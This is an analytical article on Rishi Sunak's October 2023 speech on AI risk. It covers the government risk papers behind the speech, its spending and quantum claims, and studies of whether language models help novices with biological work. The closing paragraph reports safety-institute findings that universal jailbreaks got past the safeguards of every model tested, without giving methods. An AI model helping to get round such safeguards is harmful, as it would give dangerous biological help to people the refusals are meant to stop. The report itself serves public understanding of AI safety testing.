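# Rishi Sunak's Royal Society speech on AI risk, 26 October 2023

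## The occasion of the speech

On 26 October 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister of the United Kingdom, gave a speech about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) at the Royal Society, the country's national academy of sciences, in London. He warned that AI could make it easier to build chemical and biological weapons, and that people might, in an extreme and unlikely case, lose control of it altogether. He declined to "rush to regulate" the companies that develop AI and announced a state body, the AI Safety Institute, to test their models. Much of the speech was preparation for the AI Safety Summit (the Bletchley summit), which opened six days later at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre in Buckinghamshire. The government published the text as *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023).

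Sunak, the leader of the Conservative Party, had been Chancellor of the Exchequer, the finance minister, from 2020 to 2022. He became prime minister on 25 October 2022, after Liz Truss's government collapsed within weeks and Conservative MPs rallied behind him. He gave the speech a year and a day later, at a bad time for his party. On 19 October it had lost two safe seats, Mid Bedfordshire and Tamworth, to Labour in by-elections. Labour led the national polls by double digits, and the law required a general election by January 2025. Sunak was trying to present himself as a man who took "long-term decisions for a brighter future", his party's conference slogan that month. *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* (2023), the UK Government's press release for the speech, uses the same words.

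The speech was useful to Sunak electorally, but he had been interested in AI since before his political troubles began. As Chancellor he had doubled the number of AI scholarships, and as prime minister he had created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

### Language models and "frontier AI" in October 2023

Large language models, which are programs that produce text by predicting it, had pushed AI up the political agenda. The best known product was ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. The UK Government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* gives figures showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users in two months, while TikTok took nine.

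Developers build such a model in two phases, which the UK Government explained for lay readers in *Frontier AI*, the main paper released with the speech and usually called the discussion paper. In pre-training, the model processes millions or billions of documents and predicts each next word (strictly, each next token, a short string of characters). Its predictions are random at first, but errors lead to small corrections, and by the end the model is much better than a person at predicting the next word of a random document. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on carefully chosen examples to make it good at a particular kind of work or behave as its makers and users want. Pre-training uses the vast majority of the computing power. In 2023 the most capable models cost tens of millions of pounds to develop, which few organisations could afford; the discussion paper mentions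 OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic.

By October 2023, models trained to predict the next word could hold a conversation, write working code, translate, and score well in school and university exams, though nobody had programmed in these abilities one by one. The models were also unreliable. The UK Government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* noted that GPT-4, OpenAI's best model, had reportedly placed in the top 11% on the maths part of the SAT, an American university entrance test, but in the bottom 20% on a harder mathematics competition. Models also stated falsehoods with confidence, a fault that researchers call hallucination. Programmers had connected models to web browsers and other tools so that the models could act as "agents" and pursue a goal over many steps, but AutoGPT, the most famous agent, frequently got stuck in a loop.

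The government used "frontier AI" to mean highly capable general-purpose models that can do many kinds of task and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". All three papers that accompanied the speech use that wording. The definition sets no threshold in computing power or test scores, so the models it covers change as the most advanced models improve. A model as capable as GPT-4 was at the frontier in October 2023 but well behind it two years later.

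The papers are inconsistent about whether any AI system at the time qualified as frontier AI. The discussion paper counts the models behind ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard, but a passage in Annex A implies that systems would need better memory, planning and accuracy to "fully meet the definition". *Captain's Log, Stardate 2023* (2023), a post on the technology law blog Technology's Legal Edge, called the definition the most obvious thing for governments to argue about.

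The discussion paper excludes AlphaFold, the DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, and DALL·E 3, OpenAI's image generator, from "frontier AI" because neither can do a wide enough variety of tasks. The government used a broader definition for the summit itself, and its introduction for participants, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), allowed for a few narrow systems with dangerous capabilities. Sunak did not use the word "frontier" in the speech. He spoke of "AI" throughout, which let him move within minutes from a hospital's eye-scan software to the end of human control, as if both involved the same technology.

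### How the government came to the subject

At the start of 2023 the government treated AI mainly as something to adopt. In March it published a white paper, a formal statement of intended policy, with five principles for governing the technology. In April it announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million in funding (Computer Weekly, 2023). Foundation models are large models that developers can adapt to many uses; language models are the main example. Ministers gave the taskforce an industrial aim as well as a safety one, saying it would help the country "build and adopt the next generation of safe AI".

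The dangers of AI became the main concern in May and June. Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street in May. At the end of that month, a large group of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence warning that AI might lead to human extinction. Sunak quoted it in his October speech. On 7 June, while in Washington to meet President Biden, he announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety. The UK Government's press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), cites the warning.

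Five days later Sunak opened London Tech Week, an annual industry event. *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023) already contained the three parts of the plan he presented in October: safety research at home, cooperation abroad through the summit, and the use of AI to improve public services. He reported that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give the government "early or priority access" to their models for research, and said he wanted Britain to be the geographical home of global AI safety regulation. In October he left out that ambition and mentioned regulation only to say that the country should not rush into it.

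Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur and investor who had co-written the annual State of AI report since 2018, announced his appointment as the taskforce's chair on 18 June, in a message that Tech Monitor (2023) reproduced. The government said his team would be modelled on the Vaccine Taskforce, which had secured Britain's Covid vaccines, and would have similar freedom to act quickly (UK Government, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*). Formally, the taskforce was an ordinary part of DSIT, subject to Treasury spending controls, except that Hogarth reported jointly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan.

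Hogarth wrote in the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) that when he arrived, a department of about 1,500 civil servants employed one researcher with frontier AI experience, who had three years of it. Eleven weeks later, he claimed a team with more than 50 years of such experience between them. That total is flattering because it adds up careers and doesn't give the number of staff, but the recruits did come from places such as DeepMind, Microsoft and Redwood Research, a safety laboratory. The report came out on 7 September, along with the body's new name, the Frontier AI Taskforce. In the report, Hogarth argued that a neutral third party had to test the models, or companies would be "marking their own homework". Sunak used the same image at the Royal Society seven weeks later.

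The taskforce's new name put risk first, but the taskforce kept its older purpose. A ministerial statement of 19 September, UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), still listed public-sector uses of AI among its jobs. So when Sunak told his audience in October that the £100 million was more than any other country spent on AI safety, he was counting money that also had to pay for other things.

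On 24 August the government announced the summit's location and dates (Bletchley Park, 2023). On 4 September it published five objectives for the summit and opened formal talks with other countries and AI companies.

### The three papers and their dates

Sunak told the Royal Society that the government had "today, for the first time" published its analysis of the risks, and he called this a highly unusual step. He was referring to the discussion paper and two annexes.

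The discussion paper names no individual author, but DSIT very probably wrote it. The paper's page on GOV.UK, the government's website, gives a contact address at DSIT, and Technology's Legal Edge credited the department with the paper's definition of frontier AI. That page, *Frontier AI* (UK Government, 2023), states that the paper was meant to inform discussion at the summit and did not represent government policy.

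They also named a review panel of eight external experts: Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour; Sara Hooker, Arvind Narayanan, William Isaac, Paul Christiano, Irene Solaiman, Alexander Babuta and John McDermid. The group was varied, including both Christiano, who works on keeping advanced AI in line with human intentions, and Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for challenging exaggerated claims about what AI can do. But according to the acknowledgements, the eight "only provided comments for consideration", and nobody outside government can tell which comments officials accepted, so the panel's involvement guarantees less than it seems to. Bengio and Christiano also already had ties to the government's programme, having joined the taskforce's advisory board the month before.

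The Government Office for Science, which supports the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote Annex A. Its staff did the research between April and September 2023 and thanked more than 50 experts for their help, including Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, the philosopher Shannon Vallor, and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The office pointed out that many of the people who expect human-level AI to arrive soon have a commercial interest in it. The line "Not a statement of government policy" appears under the title.

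The authorship of Annex B is less clear. Sunak described the day's publications as "including an assessment by the UK intelligence communities", and he must have meant this paper. But it names no agency or author. It lists intelligence assessments as one of its sources, alongside research, expert insight and open material, and the press release describes it in similar terms. The paper expresses its judgements on a fixed probability scale of the kind British intelligence analysts use, which suggests that someone from that field contributed to it. The published evidence is still too weak to call it an intelligence assessment.

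In April 2025, the government added a fourth document, a report on scenarios for 2030 labelled Annex C, to the three papers Sunak had released.

Sunak gave the speech on 26 October, but GOV.UK dates the papers and the press release 25 October. The release refers to "today (Thursday 26 October)", as did Sunak. The most likely explanation is that officials put everything online late on the Wednesday, worded for Thursday's news.

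### Thursday 26 October

The press release gave reporters three short extracts in advance. In them Sunak promised new knowledge and growth from AI, acknowledged "new dangers and new fears", and presented himself as a leader who would be honest about the risks. The extracts contained nothing about the AI Safety Institute or regulation. Journalists working from the release on Thursday morning had the warnings, and three government papers to support them, before they heard what Sunak planned to do. Meanwhile, his deputy, Oliver Dowden, was on Times Radio talking about elections and deepfakes, which are realistic AI-generated recordings and images.

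Sunak began the day at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. According to the hospital's *Moorfields welcomes Prime Minister Rishi Sunak to discuss AI research and safety* (2023), two researchers, Siegfried Wagner and Xiao Liu, showed him a machine that scans a cross-section of the retina in seconds and an algorithm that searches the scan for signs of disease. Eye scans can show signs of illness elsewhere in the body, such as Parkinson's and heart failure, and the hospital's researchers had used millions of scans to train software to find them.

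About an hour later, Sunak used this as the first example in his speech. He said that Moorfields was using AI "to build a model" that could diagnose blindness and predict heart attacks and strokes from a single picture. The word "build" was accurate, because the hospital had published several of the algorithms in peer-reviewed journals but said in its account that they were "not yet in clinical use".

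The Royal Society was an apt venue because it had held one of the summit's four official preparatory events the day before, on AI risks across the scientific disciplines, and its name lent a political speech some of the authority of science. The guests included people who advise on and fund British research. Gina Neff's *AI Safety Summit Diary* (2023) mentions Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, whose office had produced Annex A; Ottoline Leyser, the chief executive of UKRI, the main public funder of research; and Rupert Lewis, the Royal Society's head of science policy. Neff, who attended by invitation, ran a Cambridge centre that studies technology and democracy.

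Reporters also attended. According to the time stamps on the Politics.co.uk live blog *Rishi Sunak warns of 'new dangers and new fears'*, Sunak started at about 9.35 and finished some ten minutes later. He then took questions for roughly half an hour on jobs, whether to slow AI development, and whether his government would legislate.

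## What Sunak said, from beginning to end

After complimenting the Royal Society, Sunak said he was "unashamedly optimistic" about technology. He said he wanted in his heart to give "the easy speech", about the opportunities of AI, but had decided that the "right speech" was about people's fears.

He still put the case for optimism first. He talked about his morning at Moorfields and said that AI would change life as much as the industrial revolution, electricity or the internet had. Those technologies had brought dangers as well as growth, and he expected the same of AI. The comparison is reassuring, because most people now think of all three as successes. It fits the misuse of AI fairly well, since criminals also took up the internet, but it fits loss of control badly, since electricity could not pursue goals of its own.

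Sunak returned to the contrast between easy and right when he promised honesty about the risks, when he defended inviting China to the summit, and again near the end. The contrast let him present the speech as courageous, though giving it probably took little courage. He had announced the summit in June and needed the dangers to explain why anyone should come. The heads of the leading AI companies had already signed a public warning about extinction, so he was not alone in repeating it.

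### From the risks to a duty to act

Sunak said that if the world got AI wrong, AI could make chemical or biological weapons easier to build. Terrorists could use it to spread "fear and destruction", and criminals could use it for "cyber-attacks, disinformation, fraud, or even child sexual abuse". In "the most unlikely but extreme cases", humanity could lose control of AI completely. He connected this with superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. He gave no examples, dates or probabilities, leaving those to the three papers. Then he read out the one-sentence warning from May, which ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside "pandemics and nuclear war".

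Sunak immediately softened his warning, saying that this was "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over right now" and that some experts thought it would never happen. He must have meant extinction, which he had just mentioned, rather than a risk like fraud, which nobody doubts is real. BusinessCloud, a business news site, reported him as saying that people didn't need to be "losing sleep" about AI, which is a much broader reassurance than he gave.

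Sunak said the risks might be unlikely, but the consequences would be "incredibly serious" if they materialised. He argued that because many of the biggest developers were themselves warning about the risks, leaders had a responsibility "to take them seriously, and to act".

The first half of this follows the way people think about insurance, which is to multiply the size of a harm by its probability. A one-in-a-thousand chance of an event that killed all 67 million people in Britain would amount to 67,000 deaths on average, and a government would spend a good deal to prevent that. But the calculation is only useful if there is a reason to put the probability at one in a thousand rather than one in a trillion. Otherwise every imaginable catastrophe would justify government spending. Sunak relied on the developers' warnings as his reason to take the probability seriously.

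Sunak's use of the developers' warning is awkward, because a few moments later he said that the country should not rely on these same companies "marking their own homework". The two positions are compatible, since companies have an interest in calling their products safe and are more credible when they call them dangerous. But a warning that a product may become powerful enough to end the world is also a kind of advertisement, and in Annex A Sunak's own officials had pointed out that commercial interest. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had less to sell, had also signed the extinction statement, and Sunak would have done better to cite them.

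His conclusion, that there is a duty "to act", is also very general. It supports a treaty, a licensing law or a halt to development as much as it supports a testing institute, so he had to choose among them on other grounds.

### Safety at home and the summit

Sunak divided his plan into three parts and called the first "keeping you safe". He said that AI was being tested for safety only by its developers, and that governments alone could properly judge the risks to national security. He declined to rush into regulation, arguing that nobody can write sensible laws for something they don't yet fully understand. Instead he announced the AI Safety Institute, which would test new models for everything from bias to "the most extreme risks of all".

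The second part covered the Bletchley summit, which Sunak wanted to produce the first international statement on the nature of the risks. He also proposed a global panel of experts, inspired by the UN's climate panel, to report on the science. Sunak (2023) repeated the panel proposal four days later in an Irish Times opinion article, along with the promise of "peace of mind that we will keep you safe".

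Sunak briefly connected the summit to the economy. He said Britain would share the institute's work with the world because that was morally right and "also the right thing economically". "The future of AI is safe AI", he said, and a country that led in safety would attract jobs and investment. He offered no evidence for this. A reputation for safety might well attract firms that test and audit models, but it seems less likely to attract the firms that build them, which need chips, electricity and engineers. Sunak himself went straight on to discuss taxes, visas and computing power.

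### The supercomputer and the quantum money

The third part of the plan was to make sure that "everyone in our country can benefit". Sunak began with national strengths, saying that Britain was third in the world for technology, behind the United States and China, and the best place in Europe to raise capital. He then said the government was "investing almost a billion pounds in a supercomputer", one "thousands of times faster than the one you have at home".

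Jeremy Hunt, the Chancellor, had already announced all of this in the Budget of 15 March, seven months earlier. Silicon UK's *Budget 2023* (2023) quotes the sum as "in the region of £900 million", subject to the usual business case. It had to cover both an exascale supercomputer, which does at least a billion billion calculations a second, and the AI Research Resource, a pool of computing power for AI researchers. Sunak described this conditional plan for two projects as a single computer that the government was already paying for. He also understated the computer's speed. If a good home computer does about a trillion calculations a second, an exascale machine is a million times faster.

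The Conservatives promised more after the speech, and then lost the general election of July 2024. In August the new Labour government shelved £1.3 billion of Conservative plans, including £800 million for an exascale machine at the University of Edinburgh and £500 million for the AI Research Resource, according to BBC's *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans*. DSIT said that the previous government had never allocated the money. City AM's *Government cancels £1.3bn in AI funding as spending cuts bite* reported that another £300 million for the research resource survived because it was already in place. The resource consists of two machines, Isambard in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge, both described in Jackson (2024), *UK Government Scraps £1.3bn Earmarked for AI and Tech Innovation*, so part of Sunak's "almost a billion" did pay for computers.

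Peter Kyle, Labour's science secretary, went further that November, telling a parliamentary committee that the Edinburgh project "did not exist in the first place", according to Times Higher Education's *Kyle* (2024). As an incoming minister, Kyle had good reason to blame his predecessors, and Times Higher Education's *Edinburgh supercomputer cancellation 'is science's HS2 moment'* (2024) reports that the university had put up a £31 million building for the project. But the Budget's wording partly supports Kyle. Sunak spoke as if the money were already invested, when it still had to pass a business case.

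Labour changed its mind about a year later. ITPro's *Construction of 'world-changing' national supercomputer begins at Edinburgh University* describes the project as one that "nearly didn't happen". Builders started work in 2026, this time with up to £750 million from the government. The machine should be about 50 times as powerful as ARCHER2, the current national supercomputer, and ready for use around spring 2028 (LBC's *Construction work starts on £750m national supercomputer*). On 22 September 2026, EPCC, the Edinburgh centre that will run the machine, announced that the building's frame was complete (*AI Minister marks milestone on supercomputer build*, 2026).

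If that timetable holds, researchers will get the computer four and a half years after the speech. Its purpose has also changed a little. Sunak wanted computing power that would persuade "the best entrepreneurs in the world" to start AI businesses in Britain. The university mostly talks about aircraft engineering, extreme weather and drug discovery, although Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, still mentions training AI systems.

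Sunak was also imprecise about the quantum money. He said that the government was investing £2.5 billion "in quantum computers". The UK Government had announced that sum in March too, but for a ten-year national quantum strategy, of which computers were only part. It averages £250 million a year. Computer Weekly quotes the Budget's description of a "research and innovation programme" with four goals, one of which was the health of British quantum science as a whole.

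### The Sycamore comparison

To show what quantum computers could do, Sunak compared Google's Sycamore machine with the best supercomputer in the world. He said Sycamore needed 200 seconds for "a maths problem" that would take the supercomputer 10,000 years. Both figures come from a paper that Google published in *Nature* in October 2019. Google had measured the 200 seconds but estimated the 10,000 years, and its researchers had revised that estimate to about six seconds before Sunak's speech.

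The "maths problem" was to produce a million strings of zeroes and ones that followed a particular pattern, rather than to find the answer to a question. Google ran a random sequence of operations on Sycamore's 53 qubits, the quantum counterpart of a computer's bits, and then read them out, which produces a string of 53 zeroes and ones. There are 2<sup>53</sup> possible strings, roughly nine million billion, and some come up more often than others in a pattern that is very hard to calculate. Ryan LaRose, a physicist who reviewed the dispute in *A brief history of quantum vs classical computational advantage* (2024), considers the task's practical value questionable, though it may help to generate random numbers that others can verify.

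Sycamore also did the task badly. Google scored it with the formula F = 2<sup>n</sup> × (average of p) − 1, where n is the number of qubits and p is the probability that a perfect machine would produce a given output string. Strings picked uniformly at random have an average p of 1/2<sup>n</sup>, so they score 0, while a perfect quantum computer scores 1. Sycamore scored about 0.002, so an ordinary computer only had to reach that score to match it.

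Google estimated 10,000 years by assuming that Summit, the fastest supercomputer of 2019, could not hold the full quantum state in its working memory and would have to use a much slower method. IBM's *On "quantum supremacy"* objected that Summit also had hard disks, and argued that with them it could do the job in 2.5 days and far more accurately. This objection is the best known but not the strongest, because nobody has ever run IBM's calculation, according to LaRose.

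Other researchers found better methods, which treated the circuit as a network of small tables of numbers to multiply together. Choosing a good order of multiplication greatly reduces the work. In May 2020, a team from Alibaba and the University of Michigan estimated in *Classical Simulation of Quantum Supremacy Circuits* that a machine like Summit would need less than 20 days.

The important result came in November 2021, when researchers actually did the calculation. For *Solving the Sampling Problem of the Sycamore Quantum Circuits* (2021), they produced a million strings in about 15 hours on 512 graphics processors. Because Sycamore's score was low, they could cut eight connections in the network and still beat it. Each cut halves the accuracy, so eight cuts leave 1/256, or 0.0039. They estimated that an exascale machine would do the job in a few dozen seconds. In May 2023, *Questions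 and Concerns About Google's Quantum Supremacy Claim* (2023) cited classical methods ten billion times faster than the ones Google had assumed, a speedup that would reduce 10,000 years to about half a minute.

Google accepted the point in April 2023, six months before the speech, when *Phase Transitions in Random Circuit Sampling* (Google Quantum AI and collaborators, 2023) estimated that Frontier, by then the world's fastest supercomputer, could do the 2019 task in about six seconds. The figure did not come from an actual run, but it would make Frontier some thirty times faster than Sycamore at the task. It was also available outside the physics literature by July, when Tech Newsday's *Google quantum computer attains quantum supremacy* (2023) reported it.

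A full demonstration followed in June 2024. In *Leapfrogging Sycamore*, Zhao, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used 1,432 graphics processors to produce three million strings in 86.4 seconds, compared with 600 seconds for Sycamore. They calculated only 0.03% of the network and kept the strings that looked most probable, which raises the score. They acknowledge that this exploits a flaw in the scoring formula, so they beat Sycamore on Google's chosen measure without simulating it faithfully. They also used about three times as much electricity as Sycamore.

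Sunak's wider point has some support. The same Google paper describes newer chips with 67 and 70 qubits, and gives an estimate of about 50 years for Frontier to do the 70-qubit task. For the 67-qubit task, the estimate is 10,000 years if Frontier uses only its working memory, and 12 years if it could also use all its disks. LaRose still listed both results as unrefuted at the end of 2024, and Sunak could have cited one of them. But the 200 seconds he cited came from the 2019 experiment, and he generalised too far from it when he said that quantum computers "can be exponentially quicker" than supercomputers. Any such advantage is limited to particular problems, and most of what people do with computers doesn't involve them.

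### "AI for good" and the close

Sunak then turned to what he called "AI for good". He said Western countries were looking for ways to raise productivity, and AI could be the answer "in a million different ways". One example was the work civil servants do to put together bundles, the files of documents for a benefits tribunal. He said a week's work used to produce about 11. "Now – that takes less than an hour." On a 37-hour week, that is more than 37 times as fast. He didn't say which department had achieved this, what software it had used, or whether anyone had checked the bundles for mistakes.

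Sunak gave two start-ups as examples from the private sector. He said Robin AI was "revolutionising the legal profession" by writing contracts in minutes, and Wayve, a London company, was using AI to create self-driving electric cars. He then said AI could help achieve nuclear fusion, end world hunger through better harvests, and find dementia treatments and cancer vaccines.

Sunak was less careful about the benefits than he had been about the dangers. He had told his audience that extinction was unlikely and that some experts dismissed it altogether. He gave no such caveat about fusion or the end of hunger, although many experts would have added one. He also used a more certain verb for the benefits, saying that AI "can" help to solve world hunger but "could" make weapons easier to build.

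Sunak announced "a further £100m" to speed up the use of AI in treating previously incurable diseases, the only new spending in the economic part of the speech. This was separate from the £100 million for the Frontier AI Taskforce, which he had mentioned a few minutes earlier. The UK Government's *New £100 million fund to capitalise on AI's game-changing potential* names the new fund the AI Life Sciences Accelerator Mission and mentions Britain's store of secure health data as an advantage. Digital Health's *New £100m fund to use AI's potential in life sciences and healthcare* (2023) explains that the money was to support eight existing healthcare missions, including cancer and dementia.

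In the last minutes, Sunak returned to his own role. He called AI "one of the greatest tests of leadership we face" and said it would be easy to ignore. He said he would do the right thing and make "the right long-term decisions", a phrase close to his party's slogan. He then repeated, almost word for word, a sentence from the opening that promised people both safety and "all the opportunities for a better future that AI can bring". He made "no apology for being pro-technology" and finished on "optimism and hope".

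### How much of it was about risk

The published text has about 2,170 words. A hand count divides them roughly like this:

| Passage | Words | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Opening, mostly on opportunity | 174 | 8% |
| The risks and the duty to act | 345 | 16% |
| Safety at home | 349 | 16% |
| The summit | 381 | 18% |
| Link from safety to the economy | 104 | 5% |
| Benefits, investment and examples | 527 | 24% |
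| Close | 288 | 13% |

Half of the speech is about risk and safety, and 37% is about opportunity. The close mixes the two but leans towards hope. Another reader might divide the passages slightly differently, but probably not by enough to change the overall balance.

Half of the speech can be counted as being about risk, but most of those words describe what the government had done or was about to do. The dangers themselves, including the quotation about extinction, take up only about 115 words, or one in twenty. The passage on benefits is more than four times as long. The Hindu mentioned the weapons and the loss of control early in its report, but also said that Sunak "spoke at length" about the benefits.

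## Warnings about weapons, terrorism and cyber-attacks

Sunak used "could" in all three of his sentences on the deliberate misuse of AI: one on chemical and biological weapons, one on terrorists spreading "fear and destruction", and one on crime. In the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025* (Annex B), his officials put the likelihood of some kinds of crime at 80% or more but gave no probability for terrorism. They were also almost certain that one practical obstacle would continue to hinder sophisticated physical attacks.

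### What "could" meant in numbers

British intelligence analysts assign a range of probability to each word for likelihood, so that one reader doesn't take "unlikely" to mean 5% and another 40%. Annex B includes this scale, called the probability yardstick. The table shows it beside judgements from the same paper.

| Term | Probability | A judgement in Annex B |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% | None |
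| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Open-source models overtake the leading commercial ones by 2025 |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Generative AI fully automates computer hacking by 2025 |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | Generative AI speeds up related technologies, such as biotechnology |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | Activists and lone actors use generative AI for political or personal ends |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | Criminals' use of AI makes fraud, ransomware and similar crimes more frequent and sophisticated |
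| Almost certain | 95–100% | Generative AI lets less skilled attackers mount attacks that were beyond them before |

The ranges leave six gaps of five points each, so an official who thinks the chance is 22% has to round it up or down.

Officials thought it "unlikely" that AI would fully automate hacking within the period. On their scale, that meant roughly three chances in ten, a higher risk than the word may suggest. One outcome can't settle whether the forecast was good, because someone who makes ten well-judged forecasts at this level should expect about three of the events to happen.

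The period is also vague, since "by 2025" could mean by the start or the end of that year. One judgement appears in the paper twice, first with "by 2025" and later with "over the next 18 months", which would end in April 2025 if counted from the speech.

Officials were much surer about physical attacks, judging that dependence on physical supply chains would "almost certainly" remain an impediment to using generative AI for a sophisticated one. Someone who learns from a chatbot how to make a weapon still has to get the parts and equipment. The judgement is safe partly because it doesn't specify how large the impediment would be, so it would be right even if AI had removed most of the other obstacles. It is still the paper's most confident judgement about terrorism, and Sunak left it out when he warned of greater "destruction".

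Sunak's reference to "fear" was better supported. Annex B lists six activities in which generative AI might help terrorists: propaganda, radicalisation, recruitment, fundraising, weapons development and the planning of attacks. The first four need no weapon. But officials wrote only that AI had "the potential" to help, which is about as informative as Sunak's "could", since the phrase isn't on the yardstick and so has no numerical probability.

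On crime, by contrast, he understated the risk. Officials thought it "highly likely" that criminals would use AI to commit fraud and other offences more often and with more skill, so "criminals will exploit AI" would have been closer to their view without being alarmist. They also ranked digital risks, such as hacking and scams, as the most likely and most damaging up to 2025, whereas he began with weapons and mentioned fraud last of the three. It was reasonable to begin with the deadliest danger, but listeners couldn't have known from the speech alone that officials expected the digital risks soonest.

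Officials left military uses of AI out of Annex B, so none of its probabilities apply to a country's armed forces, and they cited no sources for individual judgements. The UK Government repeated one of these judgements in the discussion paper, saying that frontier AI would "almost certainly" lower the barriers for less sophisticated attackers. It cited only Annex B in the footnote to that sentence, so the discussion paper is not independent confirmation of the judgement.

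### Chemical and biological weapons

Sunak said that AI could make weapons "easier to build". The strength of that claim depends on how much AI would help beyond the search engines, textbooks and scientific journals that a determined person already had in 2023.

In the discussion paper, officials described how a language model might add to these. Unlike a textbook, it can tailor an explanation to the user's level of knowledge. It also has some ability to design laboratory experiments and work out why they fail. This practical help may matter more than instructions, because much of laboratory work relies on tacit knowledge, which people pick up by practice and seldom write down. A model can also send instructions to laboratory robots, or to "cloud labs" that carry out experiments for remote customers.

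The last part of the mechanism involves biological design tools, which are AI systems trained on biological data to help scientists design proteins and other molecules. One of them, AlphaFold, falls outside the government's definition of frontier AI, but the tools still matter because a language model can operate them for someone who lacks the training. Many of the tools are free to download, so their makers can do little to add safeguards later.

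Officials admitted it was unclear whether AI models helped anyone more than a web search did, because "studies do not yet control for this". A study can show that a chatbot gives out worrying information about biology, but it can't show that the chatbot made any difference unless a second group attempts the same task with only a search engine. This gap in the evidence makes "easier" a doubtful description of 2023, though Sunak was talking about what might happen if the world got AI wrong. Officials wrote that existing systems' impact on these risks was "still limited" and that experts disagreed about how large the danger would become.

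The sourcing was also thin. Six of the sixteen footnotes in the passage on biology and chemistry cite a single, then unpublished report by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological dangers. Officials used it to support both the claim that models can help with experiments and the claim that "significant barriers remain". They had presumably seen a draft, but the public could not check either claim.

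About two years later, the body that Sunak announced in the speech, by then renamed the AI Security Institute, published the missing comparison. It asked people without a scientific background to write a protocol (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for a virology procedure. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, those who used a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with those who had only the internet. The 95% confidence interval is 2.8 to 7.9, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

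Odds are easy to confuse with success rates. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, their odds would be one to nine, and 4.7 times those odds gives a success rate of about 34%, which is 3.4 times as high. If half of them had succeeded, the rate with a model would be about 82%. Either way the effect is large, and it is the effect that officials couldn't demonstrate in 2023. In the same report, human experts scored 44% on the institute's questions about troubleshooting experiments, and the best models' score was almost 90% higher in relative terms, or somewhere above 80%.

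*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a direct test of whether novices can carry out instructions from AI models in a laboratory. In the summer of 2025, the researchers brought 153 people with very little laboratory experience into a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They randomly assigned 77 people to a group that could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to a group that could use only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that companies use to block dangerous answers.

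The participants worked alone on tasks that together model the production of a virus from its known genetic sequence. They took a safety course and, before the researchers split them into groups, had four hours of training in using language models. Nobody taught them any biology. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

Four people (5.2%) in the group with models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. The models therefore made no measurable difference to the main outcome, which the researchers had chosen in advance.

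The trial could easily have missed a real effect because so few people finished in either group, so it does not prove that the models were useless. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the other group would finish. They calculated that if models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it.

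The group with models did better on easier measures. In a task that involved keeping cells alive, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The group with models also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that a model multiplied a novice's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. They ran this analysis only because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

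The effect was modest partly because models often made mistakes when a task required analysing genetic sequences, and novices are badly placed to notice such mistakes. The models did give usable instructions for routine procedures. Participants who had models found them less useful by the end than near the beginning, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

So by mid-2025 a model could help an amateur write a much better plan, but helped much less with carrying it out. This fits Annex B, where officials listed tacit knowledge among the barriers that would persist. They added that the barriers had been falling and that AI could speed this up. The results on intermediate steps are also consistent with that.

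The AI Security Institute reported from its internal studies that novices who interacted more with a model during an experiment were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such pattern in the cell task, the only one with enough successes to examine. They published their numbers, so their evidence is easier to assess, and even a real correlation might only show that keen people ask more questions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body with an interest in the result, helped to fund their trial and had a seat on the advisory board. But the researchers registered their main outcome before the participants started and analysed the data without knowing who was in which group, which left little room for a funder to influence the result.

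The trial did not test the forecast about supply chains, because the organisers provided the laboratory and the materials, and that forecast remains untested in public. The models are also now old. GPT-5 became available on day 28 of the study and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case. The trial is good evidence that Sunak's warning had not come true in any dramatic way by August 2025, but it is weak evidence about what a novice could do with a model released a year later.

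Safeguards also matter, since a model is supposed to refuse this kind of request in ordinary use. Officials noted in Annex B that some companies' safeguards were more effective than others', and this was still true two years later. The AI Security Institute has found a "universal jailbreak", a way of getting a model to answer many kinds of forbidden question, in every system it has tested. Jailbreaking has become harder for biology. Experts needed ten minutes to break one leading system and more than seven hours to break another released six months later.

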